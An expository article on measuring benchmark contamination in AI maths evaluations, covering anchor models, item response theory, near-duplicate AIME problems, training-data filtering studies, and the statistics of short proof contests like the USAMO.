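Because people and models can find different problems difficult, an evaluator can compare two papers by running an older model on both. The model must not change between the two tests, and it must have finished training before either paper came out. If it scores eight points lower on the new paper, that paper is probably harder for models.

DeepSeek-R1 is a good anchor for the 2025 and 2026 AIME. It came out before both, anyone can download its weights, and its score of 70% could rise on an easier paper or fall on a harder one. OpenAI's o3-mini also came out before both, but outsiders depend on the company to keep it available and unchanged.

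There is no comparable anchor for 2024 and 2025. A model that certainly hadn't seen either paper in training would have to predate February 2024, and models were then too weak to be useful for this comparison. Even GPT-4o, released that May, solved only 11.7% of the 2025 AIME, or between three and four problems. A moderate change in difficulty would hardly affect such a low score.

The settings have to stay fixed along with the weights. Dekoninck and colleagues initially limited models to 20 tool calls on each Project Euler problem. When they raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. If they had changed the limit between two editions of the test, the second would have looked far easier for that model.

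A single anchor model also gives a noisy estimate of the change in difficulty. Suppose the new model's and the anchor's results have the same variance v on each problem and correlation ρ. Subtracting the anchor's change from the new model's change gives a variance of 2v(1 − ρ) per problem, compared with v for the new model alone, so the subtraction reduces random error only if ρ is above 0.5. Averaging several anchors helps because it cancels some of the variation specific to each one, but none of them can have seen either paper.

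### Item response theory

Item response theory, or IRT, is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Dekoninck and colleagues use it on MathArena to fill in results for questions that a model hasn't attempted. The expected score of model m on question q is

p = σ(α(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a discrimination of 1, the chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% when it is two units above. With a discrimination of 2, those chances are 88% and 98%.

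Under the formula, the same change in difficulty can lower models' scores by different numbers of points. With a discrimination of 1, making a question one unit harder divides every model's odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by 2.7. Three models roughly fit this pattern between the 2025 AIME and HMMT. Scores dropped by 9.2 points for o4-mini, 15 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 5.8 for GPT-4o, but all three models' odds fell by a factor of between 2.1 and 2.4. Other models fit less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds fell by a factor of only 1.5, and o1's by a factor of 4.8.

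Dekoninck and colleagues fit the statistical model to all their results, including those from retired contests. To check it, they repeatedly removed one AI model's score on one set of research questions, refitted the statistical model to the remaining results and predicted the missing score. Over 258 tests, the average error was 5.53 percentage points. Part of that error comes from random error in the missing scores, since each set has only a few dozen questions. Dekoninck and colleagues recommend caution when ranking AI models with similar scores.

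This test is easier than predicting a score on next year's exam, because with one model's result removed, the other models' answers to the same questions still showed how hard those questions were. For a new exam, nobody knows how hard the questions are until some models have taken it.

Linking two years also requires models that took both papers. If one group took only the 2024 paper and another only the 2025 paper, adding 1 to the ability of every model in the second group and 1 to the difficulty of every 2025 problem would not change any predicted score. We could not tell from the data whether the models had improved or the paper was easier. IRT therefore relies on anchor models too, although it can combine many of them even when each has taken a different selection of tests.

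If the shared models have seen the older problems, IRT can underestimate how difficult those problems are. Suppose two papers are equally hard, but every shared model scores 80% on the old one, which it saw in training, and 65% on the new one. The fit will then rate the old paper as easier, and a model that saw neither paper in training and scores 65% on both will appear to do worse than expected on the old one.

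Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale so that models can be compared even if they took different tests years apart. The estimated capabilities rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the method uses no information about dates or computing power. The index is useful for following broad progress, but using it to correct an AIME score would still require clean models that had taken both years' papers.

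A single ability number also leaves out which kinds of problems a model is best at. On MathArena, GPT-6.1 Sol leads on research questions with a final answer, but Opus 5.5 leads on formal proofs, by 47.2% to 35.8%. Two AIME papers are much more alike than those two tasks, so this omission should matter less when comparing years of the same contest.

### The 2024 and 2025 AIME

Balunovic and colleagues used the human line to test whether models had seen the 2024 AIME. Many models scored higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 scores would predict, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above the line, though the first version of the paper gave nearly 60. The gaps on HMMT were much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues concluded that the 2024 AIME scores were contaminated and suggested that HMMT was less affected because it is less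 prominent.

Lemmata had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A few days after the first 2025 paper, the blog post described the models' performance as in line with 2024, which eased some worries about contamination. That judgement was based on only 15 new problems. At a solve rate of 80%, the difference between a score on 15 problems and one on 30 has a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed score inflation of 10 or 20 points.

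With thirty problems in each year and one attempt per problem, the margin of error on the difference between years is about 20 points. Four attempts per problem reduce it only a little, so a gap of 10 to 20 points is not enough to show contamination for most individual models.

Many models above the line are not necessarily stronger evidence than one, because they all answered the same sixty problems. If the 2025 papers happened to contain more problems that are awkward for models but not for students, nearly every model would fall below its 2024 level, and testing more models wouldn't average this error away.

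Suppose the average model's solve rate has a variance of 0.10 across problems, about the same as in the earlier worked examples, and a correlation of 0.7 with the students' solve rate. After adjusting for the students' results, chance differences between two thirty-problem papers could still move the average model's score by roughly 11 points in either direction. A gap of 10 points shared by the models could be due to these chance differences, but a gap of 20 probably could not. The shared direction of the gaps is therefore moderate evidence that 2024 scores were inflated, but poor evidence of how much.

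QwQ-32B-Preview is a stronger case. It scored 33.3% in 2025, so a 40-point excess implies roughly 70% in 2024. The 95% margin for that difference is about 24 points, using only this model's scores. Picking out the most extreme of 34 models exaggerates its gap, but the result would narrowly remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 34 tests. An unusually hard 2025 exam can't explain the gap, because the other models took the same papers and had much smaller gaps. This is evidence about only one model, and doesn't show that o3 or Gemini had seen the problems.

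HMMT serves as a control. If models had generally become worse at new contests relative to students, the gap should have appeared there too. Its problems are also different, so an unlucky draw of AIME problems would not affect it. But HMMT's gap has its own random error. Under the assumptions above, the margin of error for the difference between the two contests' gaps is about 16 points, so the contrast supports the contamination explanation but does not settle it.

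Together, these results make it likely that many 2024 AIME scores were too high. Models may have memorised answers, but the scores would also be inflated if developers used them to choose between versions of a model. Older versions of some 2025 problems were already online and may have raised the 2025 scores, which would make the 2024 scores look less inflated by comparison.

Balunovic and colleagues also reported that reasoning models' performance on older contests carried over well to new ones, so the models had real ability despite the inflation. A drop from 95% to 85% makes the old score less credible, but the model can still do most of the exam.

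### Studies of problems before and after the cutoff

In March 2023, before reasoning models existed, the machine learning engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and none of ten recent ones. Chance would produce a split that extreme about once in 100,000 trials, so twenty problems can be enough to detect an effect this large. The gap could still reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups.

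*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) studied the same question on a larger scale. It tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the models' September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it. It also used 765 earlier and 72 later problems from Project Euler.

Besides looking for a fall in the average, they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, and used regression to relate that count to the model's success while controlling for the problem's difficulty rating. If a model had learned solutions from public code, it should have done better on problems that appeared there often, but only if they were old enough to be in its training data.

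Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a Codeforces test case by 1.045 before the cutoff and by 1.000 after it. On Project Euler, the factor was 1.478 before the cutoff, and neither model solved any problems released after it.

The loss of the GitHub popularity effect is better evidence of contamination than a fall in scores alone, since a general rise in difficulty would not by itself remove that effect. But the Codeforces effect is small. Multiplying the odds of passing by 1.045 raises a 50% chance to 51.1%. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the regression treats a program's test cases as independent trials. A correct program passes all its tests, so the results are clustered, as they are for repeated attempts at one question.

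Two other results are harder to explain by memorisation. Roberts and colleagues asked the models to recall problems' titles and topic labels, and the models did no better on problems mentioned more often on GitHub. Difficulty also mattered less after the cutoff. One unit of difficulty multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by 0.084 before the cutoff and by 0.204 after it. If memorisation had mainly helped with hard problems, we would expect difficulty to matter more after the cutoff. Perhaps it helped most with easy problems, as He's example suggests, or perhaps the problems changed in some way that the ratings missed, which Roberts and colleagues could not rule out.

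LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems, made these comparisons routine in 2024 by plotting scores month by month. In its results, the scores of some DeepSeek models dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onward. A sudden drop for one family of models, at about the time its training ended, is more suspicious than a gradual drop for every model. A single month has few problems, though, so a model's worst month will look bad partly by chance.

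### Separating difficulty from memorisation

More recent work has better tools for measuring difficulty. *CurveShift* (2026) uses three public sets of results in which people labelled each task's difficulty independently of the models. For METR's tasks, the label is the time a human expert needs. The paper compares models released before and after a fixed date, and separates a general rise in ability from an extra change on hard tasks. The two are easy to confuse if hard tasks also have higher discrimination, so the paper repeats the estimate at several fixed values of discrimination.

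*CurveShift* studies progress between generations of models, not memorisation. But an evaluator could use the same approach to compare problems with the same human difficulty label from before and after one model's cutoff. For this to work, the labels would have to keep the same meaning over time. If contestants began using AI to solve new problems, for instance, those problems would get lower difficulty ratings than equally hard old ones.

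Another approach is to look for contamination in single questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) fits an IRT model to 11 benchmarks, with an extra "guessing" parameter for the chance that a weak model gets a question right. It treats a high value on one publicly available question as a sign of possible contamination. That question was multiple choice, so lucky guesses could also explain the high value. This method might work better on the AIME, where a random guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Even there, one surprising success could come from a shortcut or a similar exercise in the training data.

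The most direct test for contests compares scores on old and new papers, including scores from anchor models such as R1 and o3-mini that could not have seen either paper. A model released in autumn 2025 could have seen the 2025 AIME problems but not the 2026 ones. If its score drops from the 2025 paper to the 2026 paper and the anchor models' scores don't, difficulty is a poor explanation for the drop.

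Suppose the clean models average 70% in 2025 and 72% in 2026, while the autumn model goes from 90% to 84%. The clean models' odds of a correct answer rose by about 10%, so the 2026 paper was slightly easier for them. If we adjust the autumn model's odds by the same factor, its 84% in 2026 is equivalent to about 83% in 2025, so its actual 2025 score was about 7 points too high. This assumes that the change in difficulty affected both kinds of model equally. With only thirty problems a year, a 7-point difference is also well within random error. Adding problems from HMMT and other contests would reduce that error more than adding attempts at the same problems.

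The strongest models now score close to 100% on these exams, which leaves little room for contamination to raise their scores. If a model gets 97% on an equally hard paper it has not seen, contamination can have added at most about 3 points to its score on an older paper. Contamination remains important for smaller models, which researchers still compare on the AIME.

MathArena's research questions give the strongest models more room to differ. These are the scores on two recent editions of ArXivMath, each with about fifty questions:

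| Model | September 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 90.4% | −1.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 79.8% | −2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 83.0% | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 45.3% | 38.3% | −7.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 45.7% | −18.5 |

All five models' scores fell, so the October questions were probably a little harder. Kimi's score fell much further than the others. It may have seen the September questions, or the October edition may just have had more questions of a kind that it does badly on. The change in its score also has a 95% margin of about 19 points, and it stands out partly because it is the most extreme of the five. If Kimi's score recovered on later editions while the other models' scores stayed level, that would point to an unlucky set of questions in October. If it stayed near 46%, contamination of the September edition would become more plausible.

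## Near-duplicates and other leaks in new problems

Training data from 2024 can't include a problem first published in February 2025, but it can include a near-duplicate, an older problem that differs only in wording, numbers or setting. A model that learned the older problem's solution in training has an advantage on the new one, and comparing the exam's date with the training cutoff won't reveal this.

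### How a new problem can be familiar

Contest setters all draw on the same school mathematics, and sometimes they arrive at the same problem independently. In February 2025, Rute (2025) started an online discussion, *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, after older versions of some new AIME problems turned up. Joseph Myers, who served on the IMO's 2019 problem selection committee, wrote there that the committee had rejected several problems because they had appeared in journals in the 1930s and 1940s. Such checks sometimes miss known problems, and Myers listed examples from the 2004, 2007 and 2018 olympiads. For the 1994 olympiad, Armenia and Australia had each submitted one half of the same "if and only if" problem. Myers thinks some similarity to known problems is inevitable, especially at AIME level.

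When developers use AI to rewrite old problems as training data, they create more problems that a future contest problem might resemble. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training an open model on 29,405 programming problems in one stage. About half came from a collection of rewritten problems based on Codeforces and other public sources.

The contest's own problems can leak too, most obviously into the training data of models released later. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. Dekoninck and colleagues take their questions from public papers, so they now give models Python and other software but no internet connection. Setters can leak a problem before the contest if they paste it into a company's AI model to check whether it is original. Myers advises against doing this.

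Developers can also use contest scores to choose between versions of a model. The Rufus-Air researchers tested their model on the 2025 and 2026 AIME every 100 steps during its first training stage, then continued training from a version saved after the scores levelled off. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes splitting one phase of training in two because some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell.

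Picking the version with the highest score would do more harm. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a run-to-run standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. This is the winner's curse again, but the public never sees the other nine scores. Rerunning the chosen version would remove the effect of lucky attempts, but not any advantage the version has on those thirty problems.

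### Eight AIME problems with older versions

Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to look for older versions of the 2025 AIME and HMMT problems. They found similar problems online for eight of the thirty AIME problems and one of the thirty from HMMT. Six of the AIME matches were on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The HMMT match was a puzzle about the longest path along the edges of a 3 × 3 grid.

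Three of the AIME pairs show how much the degree of similarity varies:

| 2025 AIME problem | Older question |
|---|---|
| Add up all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97 | In which bases b does b + 7 divide 9b + 7? |
| Add up all positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9) | For which positive integers n does n + 3 divide n² + 27? |
| An isosceles trapezoid of area 72 has an inscribed circle of radius 3. Find the sum of the squares of its parallel sides | An isosceles trapezoid of area 510 has an inscribed circle of radius 10. Find the length of a slanted side |

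The first pair is almost the same problem. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, so the AIME problem becomes the older question, which someone had posted on Quora. Random Math's *Problem 1* solves it by writing 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, which add up to the answer, 70.

The second pair shares only a method. The solution in AoPS Wiki's *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 2* divides one expression by the other and finds that n + 2 must divide the remainder, 39. A University of Cambridge exercise uses the same method on the older question, where the remainder is 36. Many students learn this method, so a model could know it without having seen either problem.

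In the third pair, solving the older problem is the first half of solving the new one. *An isosceles trapezoid problem* (MathBuster Forum, 2015) gives the older problem's full wording, and three days later a student asked about it on a tutoring site, in *Isosceles trapezoid ABCD contains inscribed circle o* (Emma S., 2015). When a circle touches all four sides of an isosceles trapezoid, the two parallel sides together are as long as the two slanted ones. The area is therefore the length of one slanted side times the height, and the height is twice the radius. Dividing the area by the height gives a slanted side of 510/20 = 25.5 in the older problem and 72/6 = 12 in the new one, *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 6* (AoPS Wiki). The AIME contestant must then use Pythagoras' theorem to find how much the parallel sides differ, which leads to the answer, 504. *A Circle in a Trapezoid*, from CEMC,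 a Canadian centre for mathematics education, uses the same idea with a radius of 15 and an area of 2025.

Balunovic and colleagues consider the matched problems mostly easy and think they do not affect the overall results. The problems do seem mostly easy, because AIME problems usually get harder as the exam goes on, and six of the eight matched AIME problems were among the first seven on their exams. The other two were both number 10. The HMMT scores give some support to the claim that the overall results are unaffected, because o4-mini still scored 82.5% there although the search found an older version of only one problem.

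### How much the eight could add

Suppose a model would solve 70% of the eight problems without having seen the older versions, and exposure lets it solve all of them. Its AIME score then rises by

(1 − 0.7) × 8/30 = 0.08

or 8 percentage points. If it would have solved 90% of them anyway, which is more realistic for a strong model on easier problems, the gain is at most 2.7 points. The single HMMT problem could add 1 point at a solve rate of 70%, and never more than 3.3.

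A gain of 8 points could change the order at the top of MathArena's 2025 AIME leaderboard, where the five best models were within 7.5 points of one another, but only if some models had benefited much more than others. If all of them had learned the same forum posts equally well, their scores would be too high but their order would change little.

The weakest models have the most to gain from near-duplicates. A model that would otherwise solve 10% of the eight problems could gain 24 points. But GPT-4o scored only 11.7% on the whole exam, so it can't have solved more than about 44% of the eight on average. The trapezoid problem had been online for nine years when GPT-4o came out. An old forum post does not guarantee that a model will solve the new version.

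### Why comparing the eight with the rest fails

An evaluator could look for signs of exposure by comparing a model's score on the eight suspect problems with its score on the other 22. If the model's solve rate is 80% in both groups and it gets one attempt per problem, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/8 + 1/22)) = 0.32

or 32 points. Full exposure would raise the score on the eight from 80% to 100%, a gain of only 20 points. Even a model that had memorised all eight solutions would usually pass this check.

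More attempts help only a little. If the model's solve rates have a variance of 0.10 across problems, as in the previous section's example, the margin is still 26 points with unlimited attempts.

Adding models does not help much either because, as in the comparison between years, they all answer the same problems. If the eight are easier, every model will do better on them whether or not it has seen the older versions.

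A better test would compare two equally strong models, only one of which had trained on the older versions, and check whether that one did unusually well on the eight. Outsiders can't find such a pair among existing models, because the trapezoid problem is older than every language model that can attempt the AIME and few developers publish their training data. Researchers can instead create the pair by training two copies of a model on slightly different data, as in the experiments described below.

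### What it costs to drop suspect problems

Dropping the eight problems leaves 22. At a solve rate of 80%, the 95% interval widens from ±14.3 to ±16.7 points. With one attempt per problem, the smallest significant lead between two models is still six problems, which is now 27 percentage points instead of 20. The remaining problems are also harder on average, since the eight were mostly easy. Scores will therefore fall even for models with no exposure, and they can no longer be compared directly with students' scores on the full exam.

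Researchers who filter contests against their own training data can lose even more problems. *Concise-9B* (2026) removed duplicates and text overlaps, which left 19 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME and 23 of the 30 from 2026. At a solve rate of 80%, a score on 19 problems has a margin of ± 18 points. The same filtering left all 30 problems from the February 2025 HMMT and all 30 from BRUMO, so switching to a less famous contest may take less work than repairing the AIME. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) started with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and kept 80, mostly because 53 overlapped with one popular training set.

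### Searching the training data

Most filters look for text that appears in both a test problem and the training data. They often compare n-grams, which are stretches of n consecutive words, with n set to 8 or 13. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, uses stretches of 50 characters. It labels a problem "clean" if fewer than 20% of its stretches appear in the collection and "dirty" if at least 80% do.

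None of these filters would catch the trapezoid problem. The longest phrases that the AIME version shares with the 2015 versions are six words long, such as "the area of the trapezoid is". A filter that flagged every six-word match would also flag a large share of all geometry exercises.

Text filters can also fail for technical reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models with public training data, describes a filter that checks n-grams at regular intervals through each document. The first version missed one reading test because of a preprocessing error and handled another incorrectly. The Olmo team concentrated on the later stages of training, where earlier research suggested that memorisation is strongest, so it could have missed duplicates in the much larger initial training data.

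*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) combined five text checks, including one that ignores digits and so catches problems where only the numbers have changed. The researchers then reviewed the candidate matches and found near-duplicates and altered templates of problems from MATH, a set of older competition problems. They cautioned that problems their audit did not flag might still have been in earlier training data.

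Embedding searches can find problems that have similar meanings but different wording. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar content usually get similar lists. The similarity score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

The Rufus-Air researchers used both kinds of search to compare their 9 million training examples with recent AIME and HMMT papers. A search for shared 8-word sequences found 26 matching pairs, 25 with the 2024 AIME and one with the 2026 AIME. An embedding search followed by manual review found 42 more. Text overlap alone therefore missed most of the 68 known matches, even though many were copies with only the formatting changed. The researchers removed 658 examples to be safe and acknowledged that some leaks could remain.

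An audit can find no leaks and yet leave most of the training data unchecked. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 339 training problems with the 2024 and 2025 AIME and found no shared 13-word stretches and no similarity score of 0.70 or more. As a control, the same text search found 83 AMC problems known to be in the training set. But the audit covered only those 339 problems, and the models had already trained on far more text. The paper also tested the models on the 2026 AIME, which came out after all their training data. This rules out memorisation of the exam itself, but not of older versions of its problems.

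Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these searches in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They embedded all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its earlier data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test problem, they took up to 100 close matches from each of five datasets and had an AI judge decide which were "semantic duplicates". They counted any training problem whose solution would be enough to solve the test problem, including more general problems.

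They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one, which fits MathArena's finding for the AIME. They then ran several standard filters on the duplicate pairs to see how many each would remove:

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
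|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as used for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-word match, as used for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These rates make the filters look somewhat worse than they are, because the Olmo team had already filtered easy cases out of some of the data. The 76% figure also depends heavily on the AI judge. With 500 candidate pairs per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted 0.3% of them would flag more than three quarters of all problems even if no real duplicates existed. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs, and they tested the first judge on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. In that test, the first judge also missed many real duplicates, including 30% of the Codeforces pairs where one problem was a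 special case of the other. A firmer figure is 28%, the share of Codeforces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

The deeper search found far more duplicates than the closest match alone, so MathArena's eight is probably an undercount too.

### Training on reworded problems

Finding a duplicate in the training data does not show how much the duplicate raised the score. To measure this effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Each training example included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model.

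On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, Olmo's accuracy was 66% before this training. Training on exact copies of half of the questions raised it to about 88% on that half and 87% on the other. Training on reworded or regenerated versions raised accuracy about as much. Training on texts that were only similar in topic made almost no difference.

On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied half and 2 on the other, while reworded versions raised it by 9 and 7 points respectively. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact copies raised accuracy on both halves, but reworded versions barely helped, and one kind of rewording lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

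Another experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions, and compared them with copies trained on clean data. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates had these leads, in percentage points:

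| Model | Questions with duplicates in training | Other MuSR questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

If the same gains applied to the eight AIME problems, the exam score would rise by about 4 points, half of the worst case, but this is only a rough estimate. The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from elementary programming exercises, which are probably duplicated much more often than AIME problems. The duplicates made up 5% of the training data because all 125 questions had duplicates at once. Part of Olmo's lead on the other questions also came from the clean copy getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

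The gains on the other questions are another reason not to rely on comparing the eight AIME problems with the other 22. If duplicates of the eight also helped on the 22, both scores would rise and the comparison would miss much of the effect. The 8-point limit would also no longer hold, because it assumes that exposure helps only on the eight.

### Looking for memorisation in the answers

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so some tests look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately trained a model on test problems, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and then tried several detection methods. It measured how often each method rated a problem the model had seen as more suspicious than one it hadn't, so guessing would get 50%. On the 2025 AIME, a method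 that checks for verbatim recall got about 59%. One that compares the model's behaviour on a problem and on slightly altered copies got between 41% and 50%. A clean result from such detectors is therefore almost no evidence that a model hasn't seen the problems.

Another approach is to change the problems and see whether the score drops. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared models' scores on olympiad problems with their scores on versions that GPT-4o had reworded. Of twelve models, only o1-mini did noticeably worse on the reworded versions, by 4.0 ± 3.6 points, and the difference was not significant after a correction for twelve tests. This is good evidence that the models did not depend on the exact wording, but little evidence about whether they had learned the solutions, which would help with the reworded problems too.

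*VAR-MATH* (2025) changed the numbers in the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Under its strict rule, a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every version. Scores can fall sharply under this rule even without memorisation, because a model with an independent 80% chance on each of three versions solves all three only 51% of the time. A looser rule that gives partial credit is more informative. Under it, scores on the 2025 problems fell by 21.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and by 4.6% for SRPO-Qwen-32B, a version with further training.

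VAR-MATH attributes such drops to contamination and unstable reasoning. But Qwen2.5-32B came out in September 2024, so it can't have memorised the 2025 exam. Its drop on that exam must have another cause, such as older versions of the problems in its training data, less convenient numbers or chance. The same causes could explain part of any drop on the 2024 exam.

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tries to separate these causes by altering each problem in several ways. It uses 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and 5,255 variants of them. Some variants only rename the variables, while others change the mathematics and need a new version of the proof. A drop in accuracy after renaming points to dependence on the wording, since the difficulty stays the same. A drop after a mathematical change is harder to interpret because the new problem may be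 harder.

Changing the names and numbers in easy problems has little effect on recent models' accuracy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand grade-school problems altered this way, and its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points when it reasoned in words. However, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of altered olympiad problems on which leading models did worse than on the originals. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens. Its alterations include moving a problem to another setting and making it unsolvable, which tests whether a model notices that the usual solution no longer applies.

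### Does solving a variant count as reasoning?

Myers argues that much of problem solving is spotting similarities to ideas one has seen before and working out how to combine them. On this view, a model that uses an old forum post has no unfair advantage, because a student could have read the same post. This is a good defence of the model's method, but a weaker one of comparing its score with students' scores. Myers also points out that when a known problem slips past the IMO's checks, few contestants are likely to know it either. A model trained on much of the public web is more likely to have seen it.

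The AIME pairs differ in how much reasoning the new problem still requires. A model that remembers the Quora question only has to convert two numbers from base b and add up the solutions, so solving the AIME problem is weak evidence of reasoning. In the trapezoid problem, a model that remembers the old answer of 25.5 still has to recognise that the same relation applies, use the new numbers and carry out a further step. This takes reasoning, but it does not show that the model could have found the relation by itself.

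Spiesberger and colleagues call an improvement "shallow generalization" if it carries over to other questions on the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They accept that models that generalize this way can be useful if developers train them on every common kind of task, but want developers to be explicit about this aim, because the models may still fail on unfamiliar tasks. Their evidence that the gains stay within one benchmark is limited, because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the test they used as a comparison for MuSR, and reworded MBPP exercises also raised its score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%.

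Which problems to count depends on what the contest score is meant to estimate. Next year's AIME will probably contain familiar problems too, so someone who wants to predict a model's score on it should keep all thirty. Someone who wants to know how the model handles unfamiliar problems should use only the 22 and accept the wider interval. An evaluator who has saved the result for each problem can publish both scores without running the model again.

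## Proof contests with six to twelve problems

Graders score each USAMO or IMO proof from 0 to 7 and each Putnam proof from 0 to 10. These contests have only six or twelve problems, so a model's score depends even more on which problems happen to appear than it does on the AIME. Graders can also disagree about how many points a proof deserves.

Each problem on the USAMO or IMO is worth a sixth of the total, or 16.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 on the AIME. In the 2026 IMO results, one US contestant earned a silver medal with 26 points and none on problem 2. A full solution to that problem would have raised the total to 33, above the gold cutoff of 29.

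### How much partial credit helps

Partial credit can make a short contest more informative. Suppose a contestant averages half marks. If every proof earns either 0 or 7, the standard error of a six-problem score is 20 percentage points. If the marks are spread evenly from 0 to 7, it falls to 13 percentage points, the same as for a contest with 14 problems marked right or wrong.

In practice, most marks fall at or near the ends of the scale. The six members of the 2026 US team received 36 marks, of which 26 were sevens, five were zeros or ones, and five were fours or fives. With marks distributed like this, six problems graded with partial credit provide only about as much information as eight graded right or wrong.

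Partial credit adds no information when a model gets full marks on every problem. If the problems are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for six full solutions out of six runs from 54% to 100%. That interval is probably too wide for the IMO, because its organisers deliberately mix easy and hard problems, so its problem sets differ less from one another than random samples would.

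### The 2025 USAMO

Balunovic and colleagues tested ten models on the 2025 USAMO, with four attempts at each problem. These are the average marks of the four best:

| Problem | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Problem 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Problem 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Problem 4 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Problem 5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
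| Problem 6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total out of 42 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 2.0 |

The median human contestant scored 15. The three leading models were all released after the contest, so MathArena attaches a contamination warning to their scores. No model released before the contest scored more than 2.0.

Balunovic and colleagues could place only Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in the top three with 95% confidence. They could not distinguish the bottom seven models from one another, and they urged caution in interpreting the results. The rank intervals apply only to the six problems in the contest, because MathArena's test treats each answer as a separate observation.

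A test that treats each problem as one observation is much stricter. With six problems, a model's lead over another is significant only if it scores higher on all six, and no model in the 2025 evaluation did so. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five times as many points as DeepSeek-R1, but it was ahead on only three problems and tied on the other three, which gives a p-value of 0.25. Gemini also had a higher total than o3, but o3 was ahead on three of the five problems where their scores differed.

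Nearly all the leaders' points came from problems 1 and 4. If those two had been as hard for the models as the other four, all ten models would have scored close to zero, and the paper would have shown no difference between them.

### Which gaps survive in 2026

A year later, Dekoninck and colleagues reported much higher scores on the 2026 USAMO:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% |
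| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% |

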